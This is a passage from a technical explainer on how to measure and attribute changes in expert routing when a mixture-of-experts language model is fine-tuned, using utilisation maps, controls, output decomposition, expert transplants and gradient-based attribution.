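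The routing map is the difference between two such matrices, $u'_{l,i} - u_{l,i}$, where $u'$ comes from the changed model and both are computed on the same text. Its cells can be positive or negative, so it needs a diverging colour scale. Every row adds up to zero because any token one expert gains is lost by another. A strongly negative cell may therefore mean only that another expert's score went up.

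The original and changed models have to be run on the same text because expert utilisation depends heavily on the text. For several kinds of text, Wang, Li and Li marked the experts in each layer of OLMoE whose utilisation exceeded 80 per cent of the busiest expert's. The experts marked for books were largely different from those marked for GitHub code, though code and scientific papers shared several. If an analyst ran the original model on books and the changed model on code, the map would mostly show the difference between books and code.

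A single number can summarise each row. Aleksandrov, Bashirov and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Drift Is a Mechanism*, use the routing displacement, which in the notation above is

$$D_l = \frac{1}{2k}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big|u'_{l,i} - u_{l,i}\big|$$

The change in a layer can be measured as the fraction of its selections that would have to move to another expert to restore the original pattern. This fraction runs from 0 to 1. Plotted as a line against layer depth, it is often easier to read than a layer-by-expert grid with several thousand cells.

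### How a tiny shift fills a cell

Suppose that a layer has four experts, A to D, and runs two of them for each token. For 30% of tokens, the router gives the experts scores of 2.10, 1.52, 1.50 and −1.00, so A and B process those tokens. A fine-tune then raises C's score on the same tokens by 0.03, to 1.53, and C replaces B. If nothing else changes, B's utilisation falls by 30 percentage points, C's rises by 30, and the layer's displacement is 0.15. A much larger shift can fail to appear on the map. If D's score rises from −1.00 to 1.00, D still ranks last, so the router chooses the same experts as before.

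Near-ties like the one between B and C are common, especially in models with many experts. Xin (2026), in *MoE Pretraining*, calls a decision a near-tie when the gap between the last selected expert and the first rejected one is less than a hundredth of the spread of that token's scores. In small models that Xin trained from scratch, all with the same total size and active size, near-ties made up 2.7 per cent of decisions with 8 experts per layer and 23.3 per cent with 64. When Xin compared runs that differed only in rounding, the decisions that flipped in the first 16 training steps were almost exactly those with the smallest gaps.

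Utilisation can also stay the same when the experts chosen for individual tokens change. If the fine-tune moves 15 per cent of the tokens from B to C and a different 15 per cent from C to B, both cells stay at zero even though 30 per cent of the tokens have changed experts. Counting changes token by token detects this. Sakthivel, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Launch-Bound and Substitutable*, record the set of experts selected for each token in both versions and report the average number that changed. They prefer this count to the Jaccard distance, a common measure of how far two sets differ, because the Jaccard distance depends on how many experts are active. One swapped expert gives a distance of 0.222 when eight are active and 0.286 when six are. When the weights were stored in 4 bits, the Jaccard distance was larger for DeepSeek-V2-Lite, which has six active experts, than for OLMoE, which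 has eight, but OLMoE had more swaps per token.

### Counts, routing weights and scores

Utilisation treats every selected expert alike. The alternative is to add up the routing weights, so that an expert supplying 60 per cent of the mixture counts for more than one supplying 5 per cent. For one of the near-tied tokens above, with a softmax over the two selected scores, the possible measures give the following values:

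| Measure for one token | B before | B after | C before | C after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selected (1) or not (0) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Routing weight | 0.359 | 0 | 0 | 0.361 |
| Softmax share of all four scores | 0.260 | 0.258 | 0.255 | 0.261 |
| Router score | 1.52 | 1.52 | 1.50 | 1.53 |

A map of counts shows the swap at full strength, and a map of routing weights shows it at about a third of that. A map of softmax shares, taken before the model discards the unselected experts, hardly changes. The count and routing-weight maps describe what the layer computed, since C did run in place of B. The routing-weight and share maps describe how much the router's input or parameters had to change to cause the swap. Where a cell is strong in the count map but faint in the share map, near-ties probably caused most of the change in counts.

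Counting also misses changes of rank among the selected experts, because when two of them swap ranks, their routing weights change but their utilisation stays the same. *Smoothing the Top-k Exposure Boundary for Sparse Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) compared a model trained with a fixed cut-off at eight experts with one whose training softened the cut-off. Across nine benchmarks, the highest-scoring expert differed for 13.62 per cent of tokens, but only 7.08 per cent of the top eight differed, or about 0.57 experts per token.

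In a map of summed weights, each row still totals zero for Mixtral, but in OLMoE the total of the selected weights varies from token to token, so an entire row can increase. In DeepSeek-V3, a rebalanced bias can cause an expert with a low weight to be selected.

Janati, El Maghraoui and colleagues (2026), in *Router Sensitivity Under Lightweight Fine-Tuning Identifies Prunable Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Models*, compare the scores directly. They run the original and the adapted model on the same $N$ held-out tokens and compute, for each expert,

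$$s_i = \sqrt{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N}\big(z'_{t,i} - z_{t,i}\big)^2}$$

where $z_{t,i}$ is the score that the original router gives expert $i$ for token $t$ and $z'_{t,i}$ the score in the adapted model. The measure works even when training leaves the router frozen, since the scores still change with the hidden state. As with the router's weights, the analyst should first remove any shift common to all experts, here by subtracting each token's average score.

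Janati and colleagues used the measure to choose which experts to delete from Mixtral. They removed the half of each layer's experts whose scores had changed least during a short fine-tune. The pruned model scored 25.4 or 28.0 per cent on MMLU-Pro, depending on the type of adapter, compared with 44.8 per cent for the intact model and 16.3 per cent for a model with randomly chosen experts removed. The size of the score change therefore carries information about which experts the model needs, at least for this purpose.

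### Drawing the routing of DeepSeek-R1

TNG, the company that compared R1 and V3-0324, also produced some of the first heatmaps of routing in a very large model. *Mixture of Tunable Experts* (Dahlke, Klagges and colleagues, 2025) calls the technique functional Token Resonance Imaging, after fMRI brain scans. The heatmap for a single token is a grid of 58 rows and 256 columns, with eight lit cells in every row. For a whole prompt, TNG added up the grids of all its tokens, so a brighter cell means that the router selected that expert for more of them. Dividing this sum by the number of tokens would give the utilisation matrix. Without the division, long prompts look brighter than short ones, but this mattered little here because the prompts all followed one short template.

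The prompts filled the template "What happened {time} {place}?" with 756 combinations of dates and places, some of them politically sensitive. Dahlke and colleagues sorted the prompts by how R1 responded, averaged the maps within each group, and subtracted the average for the other groups. A few experts stood out in the map for refused prompts. Intervening on those experts changed R1's tendency to refuse.

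This compares two groups of prompts in one model, so it is not a routing map in the sense used here, although it is drawn the same way. The two groups contained different words. The questions R1 refused were mostly about certain places and events in China, so an expert could stand out because the router selects it for Chinese place names. A routing map that compares two versions of a model avoids this problem because both versions receive the same words.

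### Prompt tokens and generated tokens

Dahlke and colleagues made their maps from the prompt alone, so the maps show the state of the model just before it begins to answer. Prompt tokens are the easiest to compare because both versions of the model receive the same prompt. The model also processes text from left to right, so nothing it generates later can change how it routed the prompt.

Generated tokens are harder to compare because the two versions usually write different answers. Suppose that in both versions the router sends a particular expert 10 per cent of prompt tokens and 40 per cent of answer tokens, and that the prompt has 100 tokens. The original replies with a 20-token refusal, so the expert processes 18 of 120 tokens, or 15 per cent. The changed model replies with 300 tokens, so the expert processes 130 of 400, or 32.5 per cent. The expert's share rises by 17.5 points although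 the router still sends it the same proportion of each kind of token. Any fine-tune that turns short refusals into long answers will produce this effect.

Aleksandrov and colleagues measured how much the use of experts can change when the weights stay the same. They had Qwen3-30B-A3B and GPT-OSS-20B label online comments as abusive or not, and changed only what came before the comments. They tried a much longer written instruction, learned vectors at the start of the input, and learned vectors supplied to attention in every layer. They counted expert use separately for the instruction, the comment, the learned vectors, the model's reasoning and its answer, but measured the change only on the comment tokens, because those were the same in every condition.

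With the longer instruction, the average Qwen input and output grew from 153 to 2,154 positions, and the busiest expert's share of a layer's selections rose from 5.2 to 8.2 per cent. On the comment tokens alone, the unevenness of the load barely changed (a Gini coefficient of 0.759 against 0.757, where 0 would mean equal shares), and the displacement was only 3 to 4 per cent at every depth. Most of the apparent change in load therefore came from the added text. GPT-OSS, given learned vectors, produced less text because it stopped writing out its reasoning and answered directly. This also concentrated the load without much change in how evenly the router spread the comment tokens.

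Shared tokens still moved to different experts. Learned vectors changed 11 to 17 per cent of Qwen's expert selections in the first quarter of the layers and 5 to 8 per cent in the last quarter. In GPT-OSS, the vectors supplied to every layer changed 10 to 15 per cent at the start and 23 to 28 per cent at the end, where the comment tokens shifted towards the experts that the original model uses for its own reasoning and answers. No weights had changed in any of these models, so these shifts all came from different hidden states reaching a fixed router.

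To compare routing on answers, an analyst can save an answer from one version and feed the prompt and answer together to both versions. If the original model wrote the answer, the changed model processes text it might never have written, which could itself affect its routing. Repeating the comparison with the changed model's answer shows whether the map depends on which version wrote the text. It also helps to count the chat template's tokens separately, because its markers for the start of a turn and the speaker's role are the same in every conversation and can outnumber the user's words in a short prompt.

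### Training attention, experts or both

Wang, Li and Li compared expert utilisation before and after fine-tuning in four open models. The smallest was TinyMistral, with 12 layers of 6 experts, and the others were OLMoE, Phi-3.5-MoE and Mixtral. They trained LoRA adapters of rank 8 on weights stored in 4 bits and kept the router frozen. The two datasets were CodeAlpaca, with 20,000 programming exercises averaging 89 tokens, and MedGuide, with 37,000 clinical guidelines from several medical fields averaging 2,939 tokens.

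To find how much text a stable utilisation matrix needs, one study computed the matrix on random subsets of increasing size and correlated each one with the matrix from a much larger subset. On the programming exercises, the matrices for TinyMistral, OLMoE and Phi-3.5-MoE became stable with fewer than 100 samples, or under about 9,000 tokens. Mixtral needed about 1,000 samples. The medical guidelines are 33 times longer, yet their matrices were less stable, and some correlations dropped sharply even between 100 and 1,000 samples. A few long documents on varied subjects evidently work less well for this than many short ones of the same kind. Beyond 1,000 samples, every combination of model and dataset correlated at 0.98 or higher.

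That figure is reassuring about the utilisation matrix but less so about the routing map. Most of the correlation comes from the experts' lasting preferences, which both versions share and which subtraction removes. If the original and changed models also correlate at 0.98, sampling error alone could account for the whole difference between them. Feeding both versions identical tokens helps, because much of the sampling error then affects both matrices equally and cancels.

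Next, Wang, Li and Li varied which weights could learn, using Mixtral with the programming exercises and OLMoE with the medical guidelines:

| Adapters on | Experts' weights | Change in utilisation | Where it is largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention only | Identical | Largest overall | Early and final layers |
| Experts only | Changed | Smallest | Fairly even, slightly more in later layers |
| Attention and experts | Changed | Clearly larger than experts only | Early and final layers |

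In Mixtral, the changes from training attention were concentrated in the first 4 and last 8 of its 32 layers, and in OLMoE in the first 3 and last 5 of 16. The utilisation matrix after attention-only training also had the lowest correlation with the original model's. An auditor who compared only the experts' weights would therefore find the attention-only version unchanged, even though its routing changed the most of the three.

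The explanation is that attention runs before the router in each layer and the experts run after it. With a frozen router matrix $R_l$, the scores in layer $l$ change by

$$z'_l - z_l = R_l\,(x'_l - x_l)$$

where $x_l$ is the hidden state reaching the router. Nothing can move the scores except a change in that hidden state. Trained attention alters it in the very first layer, and does so again in every layer above. Trained experts act only after the router in their own layer has decided, so their changes first reach a router one layer up.

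After experts-only training, the first row of the routing map must therefore be exactly zero, provided that both versions are run on the same text at the same precision. If any value in that row is not zero, the analyst has made an error or the publisher changed something besides the experts.

Attention-only training may also change routing more than training both attention and the experts because all of the learning then has to happen in attention. If the experts have adapters too, some of the learning can happen there, so the hidden states need to change less.

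Wang, Li and Li attribute the large effect of attention to a cascade, in which each altered hidden state feeds into later layers and the disruption grows. This would explain the peak in the final layers, but the effect would then rise steadily with depth instead of forming a U shape with a second peak at the start. The early peak may occur because the hidden state in the first layers is little more than the token's embedding, so a change in attention's output makes up a larger share of it. They did not test this. The different cut-off points in Mixtral and OLMoE could also reflect the two datasets, since they fine-tuned each model on only one of them for this comparison.

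Merged models provide better evidence that the hidden state is the main cause. In *Routing Drift Alone Does Not Diagnose Failure in Merged MoE LLMs*, Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026) merged specialised versions of DeepSeekMoE, OLMoE and Qwen3-MoE in two ways each. Between 26.5 and 54.3 per cent of the selected expert sets in the merged models differed from those in a specialised version reading the same tokens. They then replaced either the hidden state that reached the specialised version's router or the router's weights with those of the merged model. Of the sets that differed, 77.7 to 96.9 per cent changed when they replaced the hidden state and stayed the same when they replaced the weights. At most 1.8 per cent did the opposite. The routers in these models had changed too, so the small effect of their weights is not just a result of freezing them.

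Sakthivel and colleagues found a similar split when they rounded OLMoE's weights to 4 bits. Keeping the routers in 16 bits reduced the drift by only about a fifth. The rest came from errors that earlier computation had introduced into the hidden states.

Rerouting on this scale could have contributed to the loss of ability that Li and colleagues found after attention-only training. But Wang, Li and Li measured different models and did not link the amount of rerouting to any loss of ability, so the connection is a guess.

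### Controls

Every routing map has some cells that are darker than the rest, even if the fine-tune had no systematic effect on routing. *ACC* (2026) trains models on long documents assembled from the records of AI agents at work, and includes heatmaps of how often Qwen3-30B-A3B selected its experts before and after this training. On a test of tracking references through a long conversation, one expert gained many tokens and most others lost some. On a test of following links through a graph, the gains were spread over several experts, and the layers that changed most were completely different. *ACC* interprets this as a sign that experts specialised by task. However, the heatmaps cover only the most-changed experts in selected layers, and such a selection would show strong cells and differing layers for many pairs of models. Comparisons with a known answer are needed to tell whether these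 cells exceed the noise.

The baseline for measuring a change is how much the original model differs from itself under the test conditions. In *Stabilizing MoE Reinforcement Learning by Aligning Training and Inference Routers*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used Qwen3-30B-A3B to generate answers to 2,048 mathematics problems in one program, SGLang, then passed the same text through the same model in another, Megatron. About 10 per cent of the routing decisions differed, and 94 per cent of tokens went to a different expert in at least one layer. The weights were identical, and the programs differed only in details such as the order in which they add numbers. Many of these differences should cancel in a map of expert use, because rounding pushes tokens in both directions, but a token-by-token count includes all of them.

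Numerical precision matters as much. In tests by Sakthivel and colleagues, storing OLMoE in 8 bits instead of 16 changed 0.22 of the eight selected experts per token, and storing it in 4 bits changed 0.53. The figure for Qwen3-30B-A3B in 4 bits was 0.80. Nearly all the swaps in OLMoE were between the eighth- and ninth-ranked experts, where the gaps between scores are smallest. Repeated runs at a fixed precision gave identical selections, so loading both versions with the same software at the same precision can remove this source of noise almost entirely.

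Requesting the same precision for both copies is not enough, though. Since version 5, the Transformers library has packed the experts into larger blocks that a common compression tool skips. Sakthivel and colleagues found that a nominally 4-bit load therefore compressed only the attention weights. So two copies loaded in 4 bits with different versions of the library can route differently for reasons unrelated to the fine-tune.

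The analyst randomly divides the documents into two halves and draws a routing map for each. Cells that appear in only one half are likely to be sampling noise. For a rough estimate of that noise, suppose that the router in OLMoE sends 12.5 per cent of tokens to each expert and that each half has 5,000 tokens. If the tokens were independent, an expert's utilisation in the unchanged model would typically differ between the halves by about 0.7 percentage points, and the largest of the 1,024 differences would be a little over 2 points. The true figures are larger because neighbouring words share a subject, so tokens are not independent. For the same reason, the analyst should assign whole documents, not individual tokens, to each half. Sakthivel and colleagues similarly resampled whole prompts to compute their error margins.

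A training seed is the starting number for the random choices in training, such as the order of examples and the initial values of an adapter. If the analyst can repeat the fine-tune with another seed, cells that recur in both maps are more likely to come from the training data or the recipe. The seed can matter a lot. Aleksandrov and colleagues trained 500 learned vectors per layer for Qwen three times with the same recipe. Three of the model's experts normally produce values in the hundreds. In one run, their largest outputs fell below 1, while in the other two runs all three kept their usual strength.

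Both runs must start from the same original model. Xin did not compare the selected sets of models trained from scratch with different seeds, because their expert numbers do not correspond. Even with the same seed, changing one weight by the smallest possible amount made 93 per cent of the selected sets differ by the end of Xin's training runs, while the loss stayed within the usual variation. The runs became less sensitive to small changes as training went on. Resuming a run on a different arrangement of processors 10 per cent of the way through changed the final model substantially, but doing so at 84 per cent barely affected it. Fine-tuning starts from a finished model, so it may be less sensitive still, although Xin studied only training from scratch.

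Auditors rarely have the data to repeat someone else's fine-tune. As a partial substitute, they can sometimes fine-tune the original model on similar public data with two different seeds and compare the results, which gives an idea of how much of a map of changed experts is reproducible.

**Unrelated text.** Suppose a publisher describes a variant as a coding model. The analyst draws one routing map on code and another on unrelated text, such as encyclopaedia articles. Cells that change by similar amounts in both maps come from a general shift in the hidden states, so only cells that change mainly on code are candidates for experts involved in the new skill. Using two kinds of text also makes the analyst less likely to miss a change that appears on only one of them. Fine-tuning changed how unevenly OLMoE's load was spread across experts on code, but hardly changed it on instruction data.

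The unrelated text should resemble the first in length and format, because both affect utilisation. For a map of routing on harmful requests, the best match is a set of harmless requests with the same phrasing and subjects, such as a question about killing a computer process to match one about killing a person. If the comparison text were encyclopaedia articles, the measured difference would also reflect the differences between questions and articles.

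## How can one tell whether a changed expert changed the model's behaviour?

An expert can differ between two versions of a model, and process more tokens in one than in the other, without changing the model's answers. To find what changed the answers, an analyst calculates how much each expert adds to its layer's output in both versions, then swaps experts between the versions and compares the answers. The calculation helps the analyst decide what to swap, because a layer's output can change for three reasons.

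### Splitting the change in a layer's output

For one token, let $p_i$ be expert $i$'s routing weight (written $g_i$ earlier), which is zero if the router leaves the expert out. As before, $E_i(x)$ is the expert's output, and primes mark the changed model. The layer's output then changes by $\sum_i p'_iE'_i(x') - \sum_i p_iE_i(x)$. Adding and subtracting $p'_iE_i(x')$ and $p_iE_i(x')$ inside the sum gives

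$$y'-y = \underbrace{\sum_i p'_i\big(E'_i(x')-E_i(x')\big)}_{\text{weights}} + \underbrace{\sum_i (p'_i-p_i)\,E_i(x')}_{\text{routing}} + \underbrace{\sum_i p_i\big(E_i(x')-E_i(x)\big)}_{\text{input}}$$

The three parts add up exactly to the total change in the layer's output. The weights part compares the two versions of an expert on the same hidden state, so it is nonzero only if the expert's own matrices changed. The routing part comes from experts whose routing weight changed, including those the router newly selected or dropped. The input part is how much the output of the original experts, with their original routing weights, would have changed because of the new hidden state.

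To compute the parts, the analyst runs both versions on the same text, saves the hidden states and routing weights, and then runs the original experts on the changed model's hidden states. Experts that neither version selects for a token contribute nothing, so in DeepSeek-R1 the analyst has to examine at most 16 of a layer's 256 experts per token.

Suppose a layer has three experts and runs two of them. Real outputs are vectors, but here each is a single number, which stands for how strongly the expert pushes the model towards a refusal:

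| Expert | $p$ | $p'$ | $E(x)$ | $E(x')$ | $E'(x')$ | Weights | Routing | Input |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.7 | 0.6 | 2.0 | 1.8 | 1.3 | −0.30 | −0.18 | −0.14 |
| B | 0.3 | 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0 | −0.30 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 0.4 | −1.0 | −1.0 | −1.0 | 0 | −0.40 | 0 |
| Sum | | | | | | −0.30 | −0.88 | −0.14 |

The layer's push towards refusal falls from 1.70 to 0.38, and two thirds of the fall comes from routing. A weight map would mark experts A and B but not C, yet C accounts for more of the fall than the change in A's weights does. B's output on the same input changed more than A's, from 1.0 to 0.2. But the change in B's weights contributes nothing to the fall, because the router no longer selects B.

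The sizes of the parts depend on the order in which the changes are applied. The formula above applies the new input, then the new routing, then the new weights. If the new weights come before the new routing, B's change is multiplied by its old routing weight of 0.3, and the weights part and the routing part both come to −0.59. Both orders are valid, so an analyst can average over all six orders, and should distrust any ranking of experts that reverses when the order changes.

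Running the original router on the new hidden state divides the routing part further, into the effect of a changed router and the effect of a changed input. In the merged models that Wang, Gu and colleagues studied, changes in the hidden state caused nearly all the rerouting.

The split describes one layer at a time. If a fine-tune alters one expert in layer 5, the change appears as a weights part in that layer and as input and routing parts in later layers, so adding up the parts across layers counts the same cause repeatedly. The split also covers only the change in a layer's output, which later layers may cancel. Testing whether an expert affects behaviour therefore requires changing the model and running it through to its final output.

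### Swapping experts between the versions

A transplant replaces an expert in one version of the model with the same-numbered expert from the other. Putting an original expert back into the changed model tests whether the change to that expert is needed for the new behaviour, and putting a changed expert into the original model tests whether the change is enough to produce it.

Suppose the original model refuses 90 of 100 harmful requests and the changed model refuses 30. If restoring one original expert raises the count to 54, the expert has recovered

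$$\frac{54-30}{90-30} = 40\%$$

of the lost refusals. For the opposite test, the analyst divides the fall in refusals after inserting the changed expert by the same 60.

In the three-expert example, restoring A in the changed model adds back exactly 0.30, which is A's weights part. Restoring B does nothing because the changed model's router no longer selects B for this token. Inserting the changed B into the original model does have an effect because the original router still selects it. If B's output drops as much on the original hidden state as on the new one, the layer's output falls by $0.3 \times 0.8 = 0.24$. Both results for B are correct. They differ because the fine-tune changed B in a way that would have affected this token, but also changed the routing so that the token no longer reaches B.

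Transplanting an expert replaces its three matrices and leaves the router unchanged. After an attention-only fine-tune, the experts are identical in both versions, so transplanting them has no effect. The router, attention, normalisation and shared experts therefore need separate swaps, usually in groups. The two model files contain the entire difference between the versions, so restoring everything that differs must bring back the original behaviour. If restoring all the routed experts recovers only a quarter of the refusals, the other groups must account for the rest, alone or in combination with the experts. The Chimera merge, which put all 14,848 of R1's routed experts into V3-0324, is an insertion test of this kind.

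Ablation, which switches an expert off, shows whether the model relies on that expert, not whether changing it altered the model's behaviour. An expert that the fine-tune never touched may be essential to refusal in both versions. Dahlke and colleagues changed how often R1 refused by intervening on a few experts, which shows that R1's refusals depend on those experts but not that training caused a change. To connect an ablation with a fine-tune, the analyst has to run it on both versions and compare the effects. The result also depends on how the expert is switched off. Setting its output to zero shrinks the layer's output, whereas blocking the router from choosing it lets the expert with the next-highest score take its place.

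Testing many swaps makes it more likely that some will appear to have an effect by chance. A refusal rate of 30 per cent on 100 prompts has a standard error of about 4.6 percentage points, so a test of 40 irrelevant experts could easily produce one or two apparent effects of 9 points. Using the same prompts for every swap, turning off random sampling and retesting the strongest candidates on new prompts reduce this risk.

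### Redundant and complementary experts

Single swaps can also fail for a reason that more prompts won't fix. Suppose a model complies with a harmful request whenever its total push towards compliance exceeds 1, and that a fine-tune changed two experts, neither of which pushed towards compliance before. In one version of the story each changed expert now pushes by 1.5, and in the other each pushes by 0.6:

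| Experts in their changed form | Each pushes 1.5 | Each pushes 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 3.0, complies | 1.2, complies |
| Only one | 1.5, complies | 0.6, refuses |
| Neither | 0, refuses | 0, refuses |

When each expert pushes by 1.5, they are redundant. Restoring either one leaves the model complying as before, so an analyst who restores experts one at a time would wrongly conclude that neither contributed to the change. Refusal returns only when both are restored. But inserting either changed expert into the original model produces the full new behaviour. When each pushes by 0.6, the results reverse. Restoring either expert brings back refusal, and inserting either one has no visible effect. Running both tests therefore detects the experts' effects in both cases, at least for pairs.

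Testing every pair is rarely feasible, since OLMoE's experts alone form 523,776 pairs. A practical alternative is to swap whole groups, such as all the strongly coloured cells or all the experts in a block of layers, and then narrow down the groups that have an effect. Halving a group can separate a redundant pair, in which case restoring either half has no effect and the insertion test is the better guide.

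Real models contain complementary parts of this kind. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Decoding Knowledge Attribution in Mixture-of-Experts*, tested how Qwen1.5-MoE, a small model with a shared expert, completes factual prompts when only some of its experts are active. The correct answer was among the ten most likely words for 3 per cent of prompts with only the shared expert active, for none with only the highest-scoring routed expert, and for 82 per cent with both. The full model reached 85 per cent. Testing either expert alone would have suggested that it contributes almost nothing.

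### Ranking experts before testing them

Because there are too many combinations to run, analysts usually estimate each component's importance first and test only the leading candidates. Li, Wang and colleagues score experts and attention on a common scale. For a single neuron in an expert, the score is

$$I(v) = \log P(w \mid g\,v + u) - \log P(w \mid u)$$

where $v$ is the vector that the neuron adds, $g$ is the expert's routing weight, $u$ is the hidden state just before the experts, and $P(w \mid \cdot)$ is the probability of the correct word $w$ if that hidden state went straight to the model's output stage. The attention score has the same form, without the routing weight and with the hidden state from before attention. For each type of fact, they found the 100 highest-scoring neurons, counted which experts contained them, and blocked the one, five or ten experts with the most.

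They measured the damage by mean reciprocal rank, the average of 1 divided by the position of the correct answer in the model's ranking, so 1 is perfect:

| Type of fact | Model | None blocked | 1 blocked | 5 blocked | 10 blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital of a country | Qwen1.5-MoE | 0.71 | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.40 |
| Capital of a country | OLMoE | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| Language of a country | Qwen1.5-MoE | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
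| Language of a country | OLMoE | 0.96 | 0.92 | 0.87 | 0.68 |
| Colour inside a fruit | Qwen1.5-MoE | 0.74 | 0.68 | 0.63 | 0.60 |
| Colour inside a fruit | OLMoE | 0.76 | 0.60 | 0.52 | 0.41 |

Blocking the top expert for capitals had no effect on OLMoE and little on Qwen1.5-MoE, which collapsed only when the number of blocked experts rose from five to ten. Redundant experts would produce this pattern, but so would a single important expert among the last five blocked.

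Li, Wang and colleagues attribute Qwen1.5-MoE's robustness to its greater depth and its shared expert. That explanation fits most of the rows but not the one for capitals, where Qwen1.5-MoE lost 43 per cent of its score and OLMoE lost 24 per cent. (The abstract gives OLMoE's loss as 76 per cent, but that appears to be its remaining score of 0.76.) Comparing these two models can't establish whether depth and the shared expert are the cause, because the models also differ in size, training and other aspects of design.

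In the same study, silencing one attention head (one of the parallel units in an attention block) in Qwen1.5-MoE cut the average routing weight of the selected experts by 54 per cent and the score by 29 per cent. Forcing the router to use a particular expert brought the score to 85 per cent of its original value, which recovered about half of the loss if the head was still silenced. So an expert can show a large effect when the underlying change is in attention, and an auditor who tested only the expert would name the wrong component.

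This kind of score treats each neuron as if it wrote directly to the output. An expert that matters because later layers use what it adds, or because it changes which experts run later, may score close to zero.

### Why routing misleads gradients

Gradients do take the later layers into account. A gradient gives the effect that a tiny change in any number inside the model would have on a chosen final score, such as the gap between the scores of two possible next words. If $F$ is that gap and $c_i$ is what expert $i$ contributes to its layer, then replacing $c_i$ by $c'_i$ should change $F$ by about

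$$\nabla_{c_i}F \cdot (c'_i - c_i)$$

One forward and one backward pass through the model give this estimate for every expert at once, which takes far less compute than a separate run for each swap. The estimate is a linear extrapolation, so it becomes less accurate as the change gets larger. Analysts can improve it by accounting for curvature, or by moving from the old contribution to the new one in small steps and taking a gradient at each.

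Neither remedy accounts for a change in which experts are selected. Suppose a swap takes effect gradually, and along the way expert C's score overtakes expert B's in some later layer. At the tie, both have the same routing weight, say 0.3. With the outputs from the earlier example, 1.0 for B and −1.0 for C, replacing B with C lowers the layer's output by $0.3 \times 2.0 = 0.6$. If the smooth changes along the way add up to +0.1, the true effect is −0.5. The gradients give +0.1, which has the wrong sign, however many steps the analyst takes, because the gradients on either side of the jump don't reflect it.

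Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding MoE Decisions Beyond Gradients*, prove the general statement. If $f(t)$ is the score as the swap goes from 0 to 1 and the selected experts change at points $\tau_1, \dots, \tau_J$, then

$$f(1)-f(0) = \int_0^1 f'(t)\,dt + \sum_{j=1}^{J}\big[f(\tau_j^+)-f(\tau_j^-)\big]$$

Taking more steps makes the gradient estimate converge to the integral and leaves out the sum of jumps.

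Xu and colleagues replaced selected experts with unselected ones in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and Gemma-4-26B-A4B, then measured the change in the score gap between the reference answer and its highest-scoring alternative. They used 158 multiple-choice questions from three hard benchmarks. They made the replacements at the last token of each question, in up to three fixed layers, and let the other layers choose their experts as usual. On 24 of the questions, each method had to pick the five most influential of 32 combinations of two or three replacements, and the researchers then ran all 32 to find the true top five. Random picking would find 15.6 per cent of the true top five on average.

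| Method | Qwen: share of true top five found | Gemma: share of true top five found |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient, straight-line estimate | 54.2% | 62.5% |
| Gradient and curvature, five steps | 63.3% | 78.3% |
| Sum of separately measured single replacements | 69.2% | 76.7% |
| Gradient and curvature, plus an estimate of expert switching | 79.2% | 83.3% |

The last row is their own method. It starts from one gradient-and-curvature estimate. In a single run of the unmodified model, it records the router scores and the outputs of the experts, including candidates that were not selected. It then follows the replacement through the layers in order, estimating how each router's scores will shift and which experts will be selected as a result. It repeats this calculation with the original selections held in place. The difference between the two results is the estimated effect of switching, which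 the method adds to the gradient estimate.

The improvement was 15.8 percentage points on Qwen (standard error 6.5) and 5.0 points on Gemma (standard error 4.5), so the Gemma result could be chance. When estimating the size of the effects, the method had an average error 60 to 63 per cent lower than that of the five-step estimate on Qwen, and 22 to 47 per cent lower on Gemma.

The third row of the table applies directly to transplants. Its single-expert effects were measured exactly, each with its own rerouting, but their sums still missed about three in ten of the most influential combinations on Qwen. An analyst who tests experts one at a time and adds up the results can therefore be wrong even without redundancy.

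Xu and colleagues then repeated every replacement while forcing the later layers to keep their original experts, though the routing weights could still change. The average error of the five-step gradient estimate fell from 0.0553 to 0.000249 on Qwen and from 0.1215 to 0.00139 on Gemma, and its picks for the top five became almost perfect. Increasing the number of steps from five to twenty had barely reduced the error when routing was left free. The gradient estimate's error in these models therefore comes mainly from changes in which experts are selected.

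Their paper emphasises that the replacements kept 91 to 93 per cent of their average strength when later routing choices were fixed. On Qwen, however, fixing the routing changed the effect of an individual replacement by 0.058 on average, more than half the typical effect of 0.108. A transplant meant to explain the behaviour of a published model should therefore leave the later routers free, since they will be free when people use the model. Repeating the transplant with the original expert selections replayed then shows how much of the effect comes from rerouting.

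The switching estimate is, for now, more a demonstration than a practical tool. Its current implementation takes more compute than running the replacements, and it predicts only the score of one next word, not a full written answer. An auditor with a few dozen candidates is better off running the replacements.

The same discontinuities undermine integrated gradients, a popular method for attributing an answer to words in the prompt. The method moves from a blank input to the real one in small steps and adds up the gradients. For a smooth model, the attributions should sum to the total change in the score, a property called completeness. *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* (Nguyen, 2026) tested this on OLMoE with 60 questions. When the routers selected experts afresh at every step, the unexplained part of the change was 56 per cent with 20 steps, 121 per cent with 50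 and 47 per cent with 200. When the routers kept the experts they had selected for the real input, it fell steadily from 37 per cent with 50 steps to 17 per cent with 200. Some of the change remained unexplained, perhaps because the path from a blank input is much longer than that of a single expert swap and bends more.

An incomplete attribution can still rank words usefully. In Nguyen's tests, removing the highest-ranked words first changed the score faster than removing words in random order for 91 per cent of the generated words. The sum of the attributions had little to do with how good the ranking was. Gradients are therefore a reasonable way to shortlist experts, as long as the analyst then measures the effects by intervention and includes some low-ranked experts.

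### Does finding a behaviour show where to change it?

The usual way to check whether a behaviour is located in one part of a model is to edit that part and see whether the behaviour changes. However, *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) showed, in a model without experts, that editing weights in one place can change a fact that localization methods place elsewhere.

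They located facts with causal tracing. The analyst runs a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in the city of" and saves the hidden states. A second run adds random noise to the words "Space Needle", so the model no longer produces "Seattle". A third run keeps the noise but copies in the saved states from a few neighbouring layers. The more this raises the probability of "Seattle", the more information about the fact those layers carry. They edited facts with ROME, which makes a rank-one change to the down-projection of one feed-forward block.

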